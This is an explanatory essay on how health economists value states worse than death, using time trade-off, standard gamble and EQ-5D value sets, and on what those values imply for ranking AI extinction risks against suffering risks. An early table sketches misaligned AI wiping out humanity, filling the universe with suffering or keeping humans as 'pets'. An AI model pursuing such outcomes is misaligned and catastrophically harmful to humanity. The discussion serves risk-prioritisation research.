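# Futures worse than death: how they are measured and what they imply for ranking AI risks

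## Why the ranking of AI risks depends on states worse than death

A state worse than death is a condition that a person would rather die than live in for a stated length of time. Health economists encounter such states when they ask the public to value severe illness, and have developed ways to measure how bad they are. Researchers who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence can use these measurements, because some of the futures they worry about would leave very large populations living in such states. Which risk deserves the most effort depends partly on how bad those futures would be compared with human extinction.

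After highly capable AI arrives, civilisation might flourish, with a great many people living long and good lives. Humanity might die out. Or a population might survive in misery, such as human beings under a regime that nobody can remove, or digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run as software (philosophers disagree about whether there can be any). Most people would rank the first future highest, but the order of the other two is much less clear. That order matters in practice because work on one risk uses time and money that could have gone to the other. Knutsson (2025) also points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures that reduce one risk may increase another.

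### A zero point and a distance below it

People can rank flourishing above extinction without numbers, but comparing extinction with misery requires a zero point, the level at which a life or a whole world is no better or worse than its absence. Extinction is the worse outcome if the miserable population lives slightly above that level, since it destroys something that still had value, but the less bad one if the population lives below it.

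Knowing that a miserable future is worse than extinction puts the two in order, but doesn't show how much more effort preventing the miserable one deserves. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 and extinction 0. If the miserable future is worth −10, replacing it with the flourishing one gains 110, only slightly more than the 100 gained by replacing extinction. If the miserable future is worth −1,000, replacing it gains 1,100, eleven times as much as replacing extinction. The description "worse than death" fits both cases, so we also need to measure how far below zero the miserable future falls.

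Extinction can serve as the reference level even if the scale of value has no natural zero. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves equates the value of humanity's future with what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. On that measure, an event that makes the future miserable destroys more than the future's entire value. In the example above, the loss is 110 per cent or 1,100 per cent of that value.

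### Suffering risk, extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity, or all intelligent life from Earth, dies out. AI could cause the first without the second. Greaves argues that the concern is premature extinction, since the heat death of the universe will end humanity anyway, and that the survival of intelligent, sentient life matters more than the survival of one species. In her view, it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent, sentient beings replaced *Homo sapiens*, whether they evolved or people built them. So a world in which AI has killed every human but runs a large population of intelligent, conscious minds would not count as extinct by her preferred wording, whether that world was good or wretched.

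Existential risk is a broader term than extinction risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in 2002 for outcomes that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) apply the term to three AI scenarios: advanced systems permanently disempower humanity, a totalitarian regime becomes impossible to remove, or humanity goes extinct.

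Suffering risk (s-risk) is the risk of a future containing suffering on a vast scale. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued for treating it as a separate category, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk grouped vast suffering with extinction, which many value systems regard as far from the worst possible outcome. They define s-risks as risks of "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the suffering we should expect in the future and could do something about. Tobias Baumann's definition, which Knutsson quotes, is easier to apply. It requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth to date. If the future will contain enormous amounts of suffering anyway, a catastrophe could meet Baumann's definition and still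 be too small to meet Althaus and Gloor's.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes three ways so much suffering could come about. It could be a by-product, for instance if an interstellar civilisation exploited conscious programs for its computing work or simulated the evolution of animals in detail. Malevolent or vengeful agents with powerful technology could inflict it on purpose. It could also continue because nobody with the power to stop it made that a priority, as happens now with the suffering of wild animals. Digital minds get much attention in this literature because software is easy to copy, so they could far outnumber any population Earth has supported. Whether they could suffer depends on their design and on which theory of consciousness is right.

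S-risks overlap with risks of human extinction. The reference entry *Risks of astronomical suffering* illustrates this with four outcomes of misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want).

| | Extinction | No extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Vast suffering** | The AI wipes out humans and simulates many alien civilisations that suffer | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
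| **No vast suffering** | The AI wipes out humans | The AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth without causing immense suffering |

The pet scenario would plausibly be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity's potential would be gone, even though it is neither an extinction nor an s-risk.

A future with a large enough population can contain vast total amounts of both happiness and suffering. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. There would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, but the unhappy would still outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by roughly a hundred trillion to one. Althaus and Gloor class this as an s-risk but not an existential risk, since nearly all of the future's potential would survive. Grey and Segerie treat s-risks as a special class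 of existential risks, so their classification has no obvious place for this case.

Whether such a mixed future lies above or below zero depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Two people who agree on every fact about this future can therefore disagree about its value. Someone who thinks a million happy lives make up for one miserable life will find it very good, while someone who thinks nothing makes up for extreme suffering will find it worse than an empty universe.

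### How health economics puts a number on a bad state

Health economics is the one field that routinely assigns values to states worse than death. It does so because a health service with a limited budget may have to choose between a drug that gives cancer patients some extra months and one that relieves chronic pain without lengthening life, and it needs a common unit to compare them. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) describe in *Time trade-off* as a cornerstone of economic evaluation. To calculate QALYs, one multiplies the years a person spends in a state by the utility of that state, a number for how good or bad it is, with full health at 1 and dead at 0. Four years at a utility of 0.5 come to two QALYs, the same as two years in full health.

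The scale can go below 0. Many valuation surveys use time trade-off, a method that values a state by how many years of life a person would give up to avoid it. In one common version, the interviewer asks whether the respondent would rather die immediately or live in the state for, say, ten years. Someone who chooses death ranks the state below being dead, which has the value 0, so the state gets a negative value. At a utility of −0.5, each year in the state cancels half a year in full health. The judgement also depends on how long the state lasts. Attema and colleagues note that people may find a state endurable only for a certain time, so that a short spell has positive value but a long one has negative value overall.

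Researchers have to describe a health state before they can value it. The most familiar tool for this is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire from the EuroQol Group that covers five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients report one of five levels on each dimension, from no problems (1) to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity (5). The answers form a five-digit profile, and there are 3,125 possible profiles. Full health is 11111, and a person whose only complaint is slight problems walking about is 21111. The worst profile, 55555, describes someone who cannot walk about, wash, dress or carry on any usual activity, and who is in extreme pain and extremely anxious or depressed.

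A value set turns each profile into a utility. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), from ISPOR, the professional society for health economists, explains that the set does this by subtracting an amount from 1 for each problem in the profile, with the size of each deduction taken from a survey of the general public. An older value set for England, in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, gives 21111 a utility of 0.950, so ten years with slight walking problems count as 9.5 QALYs. It gives 55555, the worst profile, a utility of −0.285. The newest British figures come from *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, by Rowen and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023, each of whom valued ten states by time trade-off. The interviews covered only 102 states, and values for the rest come from a statistical model fitted to the answers. This set gives the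 worst profile a utility of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the set Britain had used since the 1990s, so ten years in that state count as −5.67 QALYs.

Such a figure summarizes the preferences of a population sample, and individual respondents can differ widely from it in either direction. It is also a figure for an illness, and none of the five dimensions covers captivity, cruelty or fear of other people, which are prominent in many of the miserable futures that AI researchers describe.

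Even so, the numbers have practical consequences. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, which represents the British drug industry. ISPOR reports that Aline Navega Biz and colleagues at the University of Sheffield applied the set to 39 past NICE decisions, changing only the table of values. The estimated QALY gain from cancer drugs rose by 12.5 per cent on average. For non-cancer treatments that improve quality of life without extending life, the gain fell by 37.5 per cent.

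Some measures in global health cannot represent a state worse than death. The Global Burden of Disease studies, which estimate how much harm each disease and injury does worldwide, use disability weights. These run in the opposite direction from utilities, from 0 for full health to a maximum of 1 for a condition as bad as being dead. A year in the worst condition imaginable can therefore count for no more than a year lost to death. An analyst who used disability weights to measure how bad a miserable future would be would have ruled out, before looking at any evidence, the possibility that it is worse than death.

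### From a survey answer to a priority

Researchers on suffering risks noticed some time ago that health economists were working on a related problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives*, a list of open research questions, refers to the time trade-off literature and includes questions such as whether one would accept a day of torture for ten extra happy years. The Center now marks the list as outdated. Getting from the time trade-off literature to a ranking of AI risks takes three steps.

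One has to value a state by finding out how far below zero it lies for a person living in it. The surveys address this step directly, but according to the same page, a person might judge a state differently at home in front of a computer than under torture.

Next, one has to move from judging one person's state to judging a population. A respondent who prefers death to ten years of agony has made a choice about the end of their own life. An AI catastrophe might involve billions of lives or more, many of them not yet begun, and the alternative might be that nobody exists. Never having lived, or there being no one, is different from dying. This step also has to account for futures in which some people are miserable and others are happy.

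The last step in ranking the risks is to combine each outcome's value with its probability. A terrible but very unlikely outcome may deserve less effort than a milder, more likely one. DiGiovanni, who argues for giving s-risks high priority, accepts that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. The less likely such a future is, the further below zero its value must be for preventing it to take priority over preventing extinction.

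## Valuing a bad state by the years people would give up

Interviewers can use time trade-off to measure how far below zero a state lies. They offer the respondent two lives and change the length of one until neither seems better. The lengths at that point determine the state's utility. The task has several versions because the simplest works only for states that people prefer to death.

### The conventional task and why it stops at zero

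The interviewer describes two lives. In Life A, the respondent lives ten years in full health and then dies. In Life B, they live ten years with particular health problems, such as severe pain and difficulty walking, and then die. Life A is plainly better, and Attema and colleagues suggest that a respondent who picks Life B at this stage may not have understood the question. The interviewer then shortens Life A, and lengthens it again if the respondent switches to Life B, until the respondent finds the two equally good.

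Suppose a person values seven years in full health as much as ten years in the state. A year in full health has a utility of 1, so if a year in the state has utility u, then 10u = 7 and u = 0.7. In general, if x years in full health are worth as much as t years in the state, then u = x/t.

The formula assumes that people would give up the same fraction of their life whatever its length, a condition known as constant proportional trade-off. Someone who would give up three years out of ten should also give up six out of twenty. Attema and colleagues report that values often vary with the length of time in the question and tend to fall as that time gets longer, though the studies conflict. Values also come out 0.10 to 0.15 higher if the interviewer changes the offer one step at a time than if the offers jump back and forth between high and low. A difference of a few hundredths between values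 from different studies therefore means little.

The value x/t can't be negative, because x is a length of life, which can't be less than zero. A respondent who finds the state bad enough will give up all ten healthy years, which makes Life A immediate death. If they still prefer Life A, they consider the state worse than death, but they have no years left to give up, so the conventional task can identify such a state but can't measure how bad it is.

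Only a small part of the time trade-off literature contains any evidence on states worse than death. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, reviewed 369 studies and found that 333, or 90 per cent, assumed that every state was better than being dead. Only 29 had a procedure for valuing states below zero. More than half of the 369 asked people only about their own current health, often as part of a clinical trial.

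### Offering healthy years as compensation

One way to measure a state worse than death is to offer respondents healthy years as compensation for enduring it, rather than asking them to give up healthy years to avoid it. Britain's Measurement and Valuation of Health (MVH) study used this approach in the early 1990s, and many later surveys copied it.

The MVH interviewers first asked whether the respondent would rather die immediately or live in the state for ten years. Respondents who chose death then had to choose between dying immediately and living for ten years, starting with five in the bad state and ending with five in full health. If they still preferred death, the interviewer increased the healthy years and reduced the bad ones by the same amount. If they preferred to live, the interviewer did the opposite.

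Let x be the number of healthy years at which the respondent can't choose between the 10-year life and immediate death, with the other 10 − x years spent in the bad state. Immediate death has a value of 0, so the values of the two parts of the life must add up to 0: (10 − x)u + x = 0. Solving for u gives −x/(10 − x). If x is 6, the respondent regards four years in the state followed by six healthy years as equivalent to dying now, and the utility is −6/4, or −1.5.

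A miserable state's badness weight, w, is the number of good life years that one year in that state cancels out. Here w is 1.5. *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead* (Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009) shows what such numbers imply for a whole life. Living in full health to 50 and then dying gives the same total QALYs as living in full health to 52 and then spending a final year at a utility of −2.

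The MVH task deliberately put the bad years before the healthy ones. George Torrance, who helped to invent time trade-off, had used the opposite order. Tilling and colleagues explain that a respondent who saw the healthy years first might plan to enjoy them and then end their life before the bad ones began, so their answer would not measure how bad the state was. Putting the bad years first ruled out that plan but made the scenario less believable, since few people expect to recover completely from a condition that bad. Respondents may also judge years of illness more leniently when recovery follows than when death does.

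A bigger difficulty is that values above and below zero come from different tasks. In the conventional task, t stays at ten, so each year traded changes the value by 0.1. In the MVH task, x appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so each extra healthy year changes the value by more than the last. Going from five healthy years to six lowers the value from −1 to −1.5, but going from eight to nine lowers it from −4 to −9. Devlin and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the trade-offs people make. Because a few extreme answers could dominate an average, the MVH researchers rescaled the negative values to lie between −1 and 0. Their published figures are therefore not simple averages of −x/(10 − x).

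Switching tasks also seemed to affect the answers. In a 2005 analysis cited by Devlin and colleagues, Stalmeier and colleagues compared neighbouring states in the MVH ranking. The differences in value just above or just below zero were at least twice as large as those elsewhere on the scale, so states rated worse than death tended to be rated a good deal worse. People may really feel that way, but Devlin and colleagues suspect that respondents may also concentrate on how dreadful a state is because they have just made the disturbing declaration that it is worse than death.

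### Placing healthy years in front of the bad ones

Lead-time trade-off, which Devlin and colleagues developed from a 2006 study by Robinson and Spencer, starts both lives with some years in full health, so that a respondent who wants to avoid a terrible state still has healthy years to give up. Life B now consists of ten healthy years, the lead time, followed by ten years in the state. Life A consists only of healthy years, and the interviewer varies their number, y, until the respondent has no preference between the two lives.

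At that point 10 + 10u = y, so u = (y − 10)/10. One formula now covers both sides of zero:

- If y is 17, the ten years in the state are worth as much as seven healthy years, and the utility is 0.7, the same as in the conventional example.
- If y is 10, the years in the state add nothing to the healthy years before them, and the utility is 0.
- If y is 4, the respondent would give up six of the ten healthy years to avoid the bad years that follow, and the utility is −0.6.

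A perfectly consistent person would get the same value from either method. Someone who values a state at −0.6 in the lead-time task should find the two options in the MVH task equally good when x is 3.75, since −3.75/6.25 is also −0.6. But a person who values a state at −1.5 would need to give up fifteen healthy years, and a ten-year lead time has only ten to give up, so the lowest value it can record is −1.

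In their pilot, Devlin and colleagues found that some people used up all ten years of lead time, so they lengthened it to fifteen for the main study. In interviews, 109 members of the public in South Yorkshire each valued ten moderate to severe states. The method was workable, and the gap around zero seemed to disappear.

Larger trials went less well. The EuroQol Group tested versions of the task with about 400 people in each of four countries (Canada, England, the Netherlands and the United States) and with 6,222 people online in the Netherlands. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) reports that respondents gave up more lead time when they were offered more, although the state they were valuing had not changed. Many people traded away all the time available to avoid states that were clearly not severe. Many others seem to have rushed. Respondents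 in the online study spent a median of 17 seconds on each state, and a large number stopped at a value of exactly 0, which rates a state as equal to being dead, for a wide range of illnesses.

These results make it hard to trust lead-time values for mild and moderate states. They also raise doubt about the values for severe states, since the amount of time offered should not affect how bad an illness is rated.

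### The composite method

The EuroQol Group's solution was to keep the conventional task for states better than death and use lead time only for the rest. Every valuation in this composite time trade-off starts by comparing ten years in full health (Life A) with ten years in the state (Life B). If the respondent settles on a positive number of healthy years, x, the task ends and the utility is x/10. If they give up all ten years, Life A returns to ten healthy years and Life B becomes ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. The interviewer then proceeds as in the lead-time task and calculates the utility as (y − 10)/10, where y is the number of healthy years in Life A that the respondent considers as good as Life B.

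Respondents first practise with the interviewer, who explains the task using the example of living in a wheelchair. The interviewer then asks them to imagine a state so bad that they would prefer to die immediately. This shows them the second screen in case they need it later.

The second screen adds an assumption to those of the conventional task. The formula treats the ten years of illness as having a fixed value that can be added to the value of the healthy years before them, which economists call additive independence. This assumption fails for a person who would find illness harder to bear after a decade of good health, or easier because they had lived well first. Also, a state better than death starts today, but a state worse than death starts in ten years, so a respondent who cares less about the distant future will give up fewer years to avoid the latter. That would pull the negative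 values towards zero.

Janssen and colleagues tested the method in face-to-face interviews with 121 people in Rotterdam, each of whom valued ten states. The median valuation took 68 seconds. Of the respondents, 98 per cent said the instructions were clear, but 60 per cent found it difficult to decide exactly where the two lives became equal, which is a reason to be cautious about any single answer, even from a careful respondent.

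The averages looked sensible. Slight problems with walking (profile 21111) had a mean value of 0.946, and nobody placed mild states below zero, whereas some online respondents had. The worst state in the test was 53555, which combines moderate problems with self-care and extreme problems on every other dimension. Its mean value was −0.104, but the median was 0 and the standard deviation was 0.612, which is very wide on a scale from −1 to 1. Answers for severe states bunched at 0, meaning about as bad as being dead, and at −1, the lowest answer the task allowed. A mean slightly below zero therefore doesn't show that people agreed the state was slightly worse than death.

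In 2012 the EuroQol Group made the composite method the core of its standard protocol for the EQ-5D-5L, with trained interviewers and common software. Earlier national surveys had differed in their questions, time spans and treatment of negative values, so their results were hard to compare.

### Three value sets for Britain

Britain's first EQ-5D value set came from the MVH interviews. It belongs to the EQ-5D-3L, an older version of the questionnaire with three levels per dimension and therefore only 243 profiles. Over a third of these profiles have values below zero. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) describe a feature of the statistical model that helps explain why. Besides the usual deduction for each problem, the model subtracts 0.269 from any profile with at least one extreme problem, which includes 211 of the 243 profiles.

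The England EQ-5D-5L value set, published in 2018, is based on interviews with 996 people. Each completed ten composite time trade-off tasks and seven discrete choice tasks, in which the respondent picks the better of two described states. A single model combined both kinds of answer. The results were much milder than those of the MVH study. The worst profile was only about half as far below zero, and *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that just 5.1 per cent of profiles were worse than dead.

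NICE never adopted that set. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) had commissioned an independent review of it. The reviewers' main concerns were how some of the interviews had been conducted and how logically inconsistent answers had been treated, such as a higher value for a state that is worse in every respect (Cheng, Li and Thakumar 2026, *EQ-5D population norms for England*). The team that had produced the set rejected the criticisms and published a defence (NICE and DHSC, *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L*). The dispute was never settled, and in 2019 NICE told companies in its *Position statement* to keep using the older set and to convert any five-level answers to it with a statistical mapping.

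NICE also asked for a new survey with stricter checks, which became the UK EQ-5D-5L set of 2026. Its interviewers used only composite time trade-off and held 1,102 of the 1,200 interviews by video call. Independent experts checked data quality at five points during the study. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, respondents could mark answers they would reconsider, and the researchers left those out. They then fitted a Tobit model, a regression designed for data in which many answers fall exactly at a limit.

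NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, an April 2026 consultation document, argued that the older set was unlikely to reflect current public views because the population, health care and awareness of health had changed since the early 1990s. It also acknowledged that switching to the new set could disadvantage some people with chronic and disabling conditions, because their treatments might look less cost-effective. Cheng and colleagues report that an interim methods statement from NICE replaced the 2019 position and has required the new set in all standard analyses for adults since 27 August 2026.

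The figures in the table come from different questionnaires and surveys, so only some of the rows allow a direct comparison.

| | UK EQ-5D-3L | England EQ-5D-5L | UK EQ-5D-5L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task for states worse than death** | MVH | Composite, combined with discrete choices | Composite |
| **Number of profiles** | 243 | 3,125 | 3,125 |
| **Value of the worst profile** | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |
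| **Profiles below zero** | Over a third | 5.1% | About 13% (estimate) |
| **Adults in England scoring below zero** | 1.5% (2014) | 0.7% (2017) | 1.2% (2017) |

The estimate that about 13 per cent of values in the new set are negative assumes that they follow a bell curve with the mean (0.322 across all profiles) and variance (0.084) that Biz and colleagues report. The same calculation gives 33 per cent for the older UK set, close to the actual share, so the approximation seems reasonable. The older and newer UK sets have nearly the same lowest value but very different numbers of states below zero.

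Part of that difference comes from the questionnaires, because adding levels changes which profiles are possible. In the three-level version, 87 per cent of the possible profiles include at least one extreme problem, compared with 67 per cent in the five-level version. The share of profiles below zero can therefore fall even if nobody's health or opinions change.

Counting people avoids this problem. Cheng and colleagues applied the value sets to the Health Survey for England, in which thousands of adults describe their own health. With the new set, 1.2 per cent of adults in 2017 were in a state with a negative value. The lowest score in the sample was −0.523, so no one reported the worst profile. The share in the whole population may be higher, because the survey covers only private households, not institutions such as care homes. A negative score also doesn't mean that the person would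 rather be dead, because the values come from members of the public who imagined the state, and people living in it may see it differently.

The two five-level sets give similar average scores for the population as a whole, 0.891 and 0.885, but differ more for people who called their own health very bad, whose average was 0.243 with the new UK set and 0.313 with the England set. Cheng and colleagues trace most of the gap in severe states to the deductions for pain. They also warn against assuming that the newer set is closer to the truth, since there is no outside standard for checking either one.

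*Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), reports that anxiety and depression now carry more weight relative to the other dimensions than they did in the 1990s, while mobility and self-care carry less. Pain remains the biggest concern overall. The change may partly reflect the new questionnaire and interview method, but it is relevant to miserable futures, in which pain and mental anguish are likely to matter more than difficulty walking.

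The worst profile the questionnaire can describe has a badness weight of 0.285 in the England set and 0.567 in the new UK set. The weights differ by a factor of two, although both surveys used composite time trade-off and interviewed largely the same population about ten years apart. Even at the higher weight, a year of extreme pain, extreme anxiety and complete dependence cancels out less than seven months of healthy life. Many of the people who chose the lowest possible answer in the interviews would presumably have put the weight far higher.

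## Valuing a bad state by the risk people would accept

Interviewers can also work out how bad a state is from the risks people would take to avoid it. In a standard gamble, the interviewer varies a probability and keeps the number of years fixed. This method can record far lower values than composite time trade-off, whose scale stops at −1.

### Why a probability can measure a value

The standard gamble is based on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet a few conditions, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

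One condition is that the person can rank all the options without going in a circle. Another is that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which one the person prefers. A third, called continuity, is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then at some probability a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. In a standard gamble, the interviewer searches for that probability.

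The theory does not fix the zero point or the size of a unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Once full health is set at 1 and being dead at 0, a person's choices determine every other value.

The blog Healthcare Economist gives the example of someone who can speak only artificially. They can live out their remaining years that way, or take a gamble that gives them full health for those years with probability p and immediate death with probability 1 − p. If they find the two options equally good when p is 0.9, the utility of living with artificial speech is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. For any state better than death, the utility is the value of p at which the person finds the two options equally good.

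For a state worse than death, the state and death change places. The safe option is now to die immediately. The gamble offers ten years in full health with probability p and ten years in the bad state with probability 1 − p. When the respondent finds the two options equally good, the expected utility of the gamble must be 0, the value of being dead:

p × 1 + (1 − p)u = 0, so u = −p/(1 − p).

| Chance of full health the person requires (p) | Risk of the bad state they accept (1 − p) | Utility of the bad state |
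|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | −1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | −9 |
| 0.99 | 1% | −99 |

The badness weight is therefore p/(1 − p), which equals the lowest odds the person would accept. For example, when p is 0.9, the odds are nine to one and the weight is 9.

Under the formula, the −0.567 that the new UK value set gives the worst EQ-5D profile corresponds to a p of 0.36. A person who held that value would accept a gamble with a 36 per cent chance of ten healthy years and a 64 per cent chance of ten years in that state, rather than die now. Anyone who would refuse that gamble rates the state lower than the value set does.

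The utility falls without limit as p approaches 1, and small changes in p near 1 have large effects. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the utility only from −1 to −1.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers it from −49 to −99, and few respondents could say with confidence which of the last two probabilities they meant. Some analysts avoid such extreme numbers by recording −p instead of −p/(1 − p). An answer of 0.99 then counts as −0.99, which keeps the averages stable but discards most of what the respondent expressed.

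A respondent who refuses the gamble however small the risk has no finite utility for the bad state. They violate the continuity condition, at least if they mean the refusal literally and would still refuse at a risk of one in a trillion.

### Gambles on illnesses that some people fear more than death

Patrick, Starks and colleagues (1994), in *Measuring Preferences for Health States Worse than Death*, asked healthy adults and nursing home residents to value severe constant pain, dementia and coma using the standard gamble, the time trade-off and two simpler rating methods. Among people who could complete the tasks, the methods were about equally demanding and equally good at identifying states worse than death. But most of the nursing home residents couldn't understand or finish the tasks, so these methods may exclude many of the people with the most experience of severe illness.

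Most respondents rated severe constant pain as better than death, but they were more likely to rate dementia and coma as equal to or worse than death. Someone in a coma presumably suffers little or not at all. People who call a coma worse than death may be thinking of lost dignity or the burden on their family, so a negative value doesn't always measure suffering.

Including negative values can change how much a treatment seems to achieve. Franic and Pathak (2003), in *Effect of Including (Versus Excluding) Fates Worse than Death on Utility Measurement*, asked 119 women to value three hypothetical breast cancer states (cure, treatment and recurrence). They used the standard gamble and a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark how good a state is. Some women considered recurrence worse than death. The changes in utility were significantly larger for these women than for those who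 ranked death last, and excluding negative values made the changes smaller.

Suppose a woman values a cure at 0.9 and a recurrence at −0.5. Curing her rather than letting the cancer return then gains 1.4, but a study that treats every negative value as 0 would record a gain of only 0.9. The further below 0 she values a recurrence, the more such a study understates the benefit of preventing it.

### Why people's answers depend on the method

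A standard gamble usually gives a higher utility than a time trade-off for the same state, if that state is better than death. The two would agree if both measured the same thing without error. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) compared them in 97 students in Rotterdam, who imagined falling ill at 50 with twenty years left to live. The researchers deliberately chose states that nobody was likely to consider worse than death.

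| EQ-5D-5L profile | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **21211** (slight problems with walking and usual activities) | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| **31221** (moderate problems with walking, slight pain and slight problems with usual activities) | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| **32341** (severe pain and slight to moderate problems with walking, self-care and usual activities) | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

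Economists used to explain the gap by how people value time. Many people care less about distant years than near ones, which makes them more willing to give up years at the end of life and so lowers time trade-off values. The gamble avoids this effect because both lives in it last equally long. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, argued that this explained only part of the gap, because people don't treat risk as expected utility theory assumes.

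One reason is probability weighting. People tend to overweight probabilities below about 0.35 and underweight those above it. In an example from Bleichrodt, a respondent requires a 0.70 chance of full health to accept the gamble, but treats that chance as if it were 0.55. The standard formula then gives the state a utility of 0.70, although the respondent's true utility for it is 0.55.

Another reason is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A respondent in a gamble probably takes the certain option as their starting point. Full health would then be a gain and death a loss, so they demand a higher chance of full health than they would if they weighed the two evenly. Both habits make the state look better than the person thinks it is. In time trade-off, loss aversion also raises values, but people give distant years less weight, which lowers values. Bleichrodt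 suggests that these errors may roughly cancel out, which would explain why some studies found that time trade-off values matched people's preferences better.

For states worse than death, the same habits should make states look worse than people think they are, because the certain option is now death. A risk-averse respondent will demand a very high chance of full health before giving up certain death, and all of that caution is counted in the formula as badness of the state. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found that people avoid risk when a loss is unlikely, and a small chance of a terrible state is a loss of that kind.

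The size of the error can be estimated with a common formula for probability weighting. If π(p) is the weight a person gives to probability p, then

π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where a γ of 1 means no distortion and a lower γ means more. The corrected utility of a state worse than death is −π(p)/(1 − π(p)). Lipman and colleagues found a median γ of 0.92 for gains, which would change an answer of 0.99 from −99 to about −66. Studies of gambles over money have often found stronger distortion. With a γ of 0.6, the same answer gives only −9.7, and an answer of 0.9 gives −2.4 instead of −9.

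Loss aversion can matter as much. The median student in the Rotterdam study gave a lost year of life twice the weight of a gained one. If someone judges gains and losses relative to death, the certain option, and feels losses twice as strongly, the true badness weight is half of p/(1 − p). Someone who instead compares every outcome with their present good health would see death as a loss too, so their answer would need a different correction.

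### Attempts to correct the answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, derived formulas that remove both distortions. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. If a person answers p, π is the weight they give a probability, and λ is the weight they give a loss relative to a gain, the corrected utility for a state better than death is π(p)/(π(p) + λπ(1 − p)). For a person who answers 0.75, has a λ of 2 and doesn't distort probabilities, the corrected utility is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6. In an experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between utilities measured by varying the probability in a gamble and those measured by varying the certain outcome.

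Lipman and colleagues measured each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and attitude to length of life. After they corrected for all three, the two methods no longer differed significantly. But the gap remained when they fitted standard curves instead of using each student's measured pattern.

Agreement between the methods doesn't prove that the corrected values are right. Slight problems with walking and usual activities came out at about 0.5, which would mean that they halve the value of a year, while the Dutch national value set gives the same profile 0.876. The students' uncorrected answers were already much lower than 0.876, and 29 of the 97 students rated at least one state below another that was no better in any respect.

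Researchers can also make both options risky. Robinson, Spencer and Moffatt (2014), in *A framework for estimating health state utility values*, gave 60 students a choice between two treatments. Treatment A carried a fixed risk of the bad state, and the students set the risk of immediate death in Treatment B that would make the two equally good. Both treatments otherwise led to full health. Expected utility theory tends to predict choices better when both options are risky. Another advantage is that the task works the same way for values above and below zero.

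If someone would accept a risk d of death to avoid a risk q of the bad state, the state's utility is 1 − d/q. A student who would accept a 40 per cent risk of death to avoid a 20 per cent risk of the state gives it a value of −1. Values again have a lower limit, because d can't exceed 100 per cent. With a 20 per cent risk of the state, the limit is −4, so researchers who want to record lower values must use a smaller risk of the state.

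The worst state in the study left a person unable to carry on their usual activities and extremely anxious or depressed, with milder problems in the other three dimensions. Its mean value was 0.214, but the median was 0.5 and the standard deviation was 0.716, so a minority of very low answers pulled the mean down. The researchers also estimated values from simple choices between treatments. When they allowed for probability weighting, their estimate for this state fell from 0.336 to 0.245. Their weighting curve has the opposite effect on the 40 per cent answer above, raising the value it implies from −1 to about −0.5. Choices that involved death produced the most erratic answers, which suggests that people found them hardest.

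Whether to remove these distortions depends on how the numbers will be used. Bleichrodt regards them as biases that should not influence policy, but under some ethical views, extra caution about terrible outcomes is justified. Either way, a badness weight of 99 from an uncorrected gamble is weak evidence that the person would give up 99 good years to avoid one bad year.

### Heaven, hell and oblivion

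In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked his social media followers about a more extreme gamble, which he describes in Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results*. He asked how certain of going to heaven they would need to be to prefer a world with both heaven and hell to one where death always leads to oblivion. He told them to consider only their own happiness.

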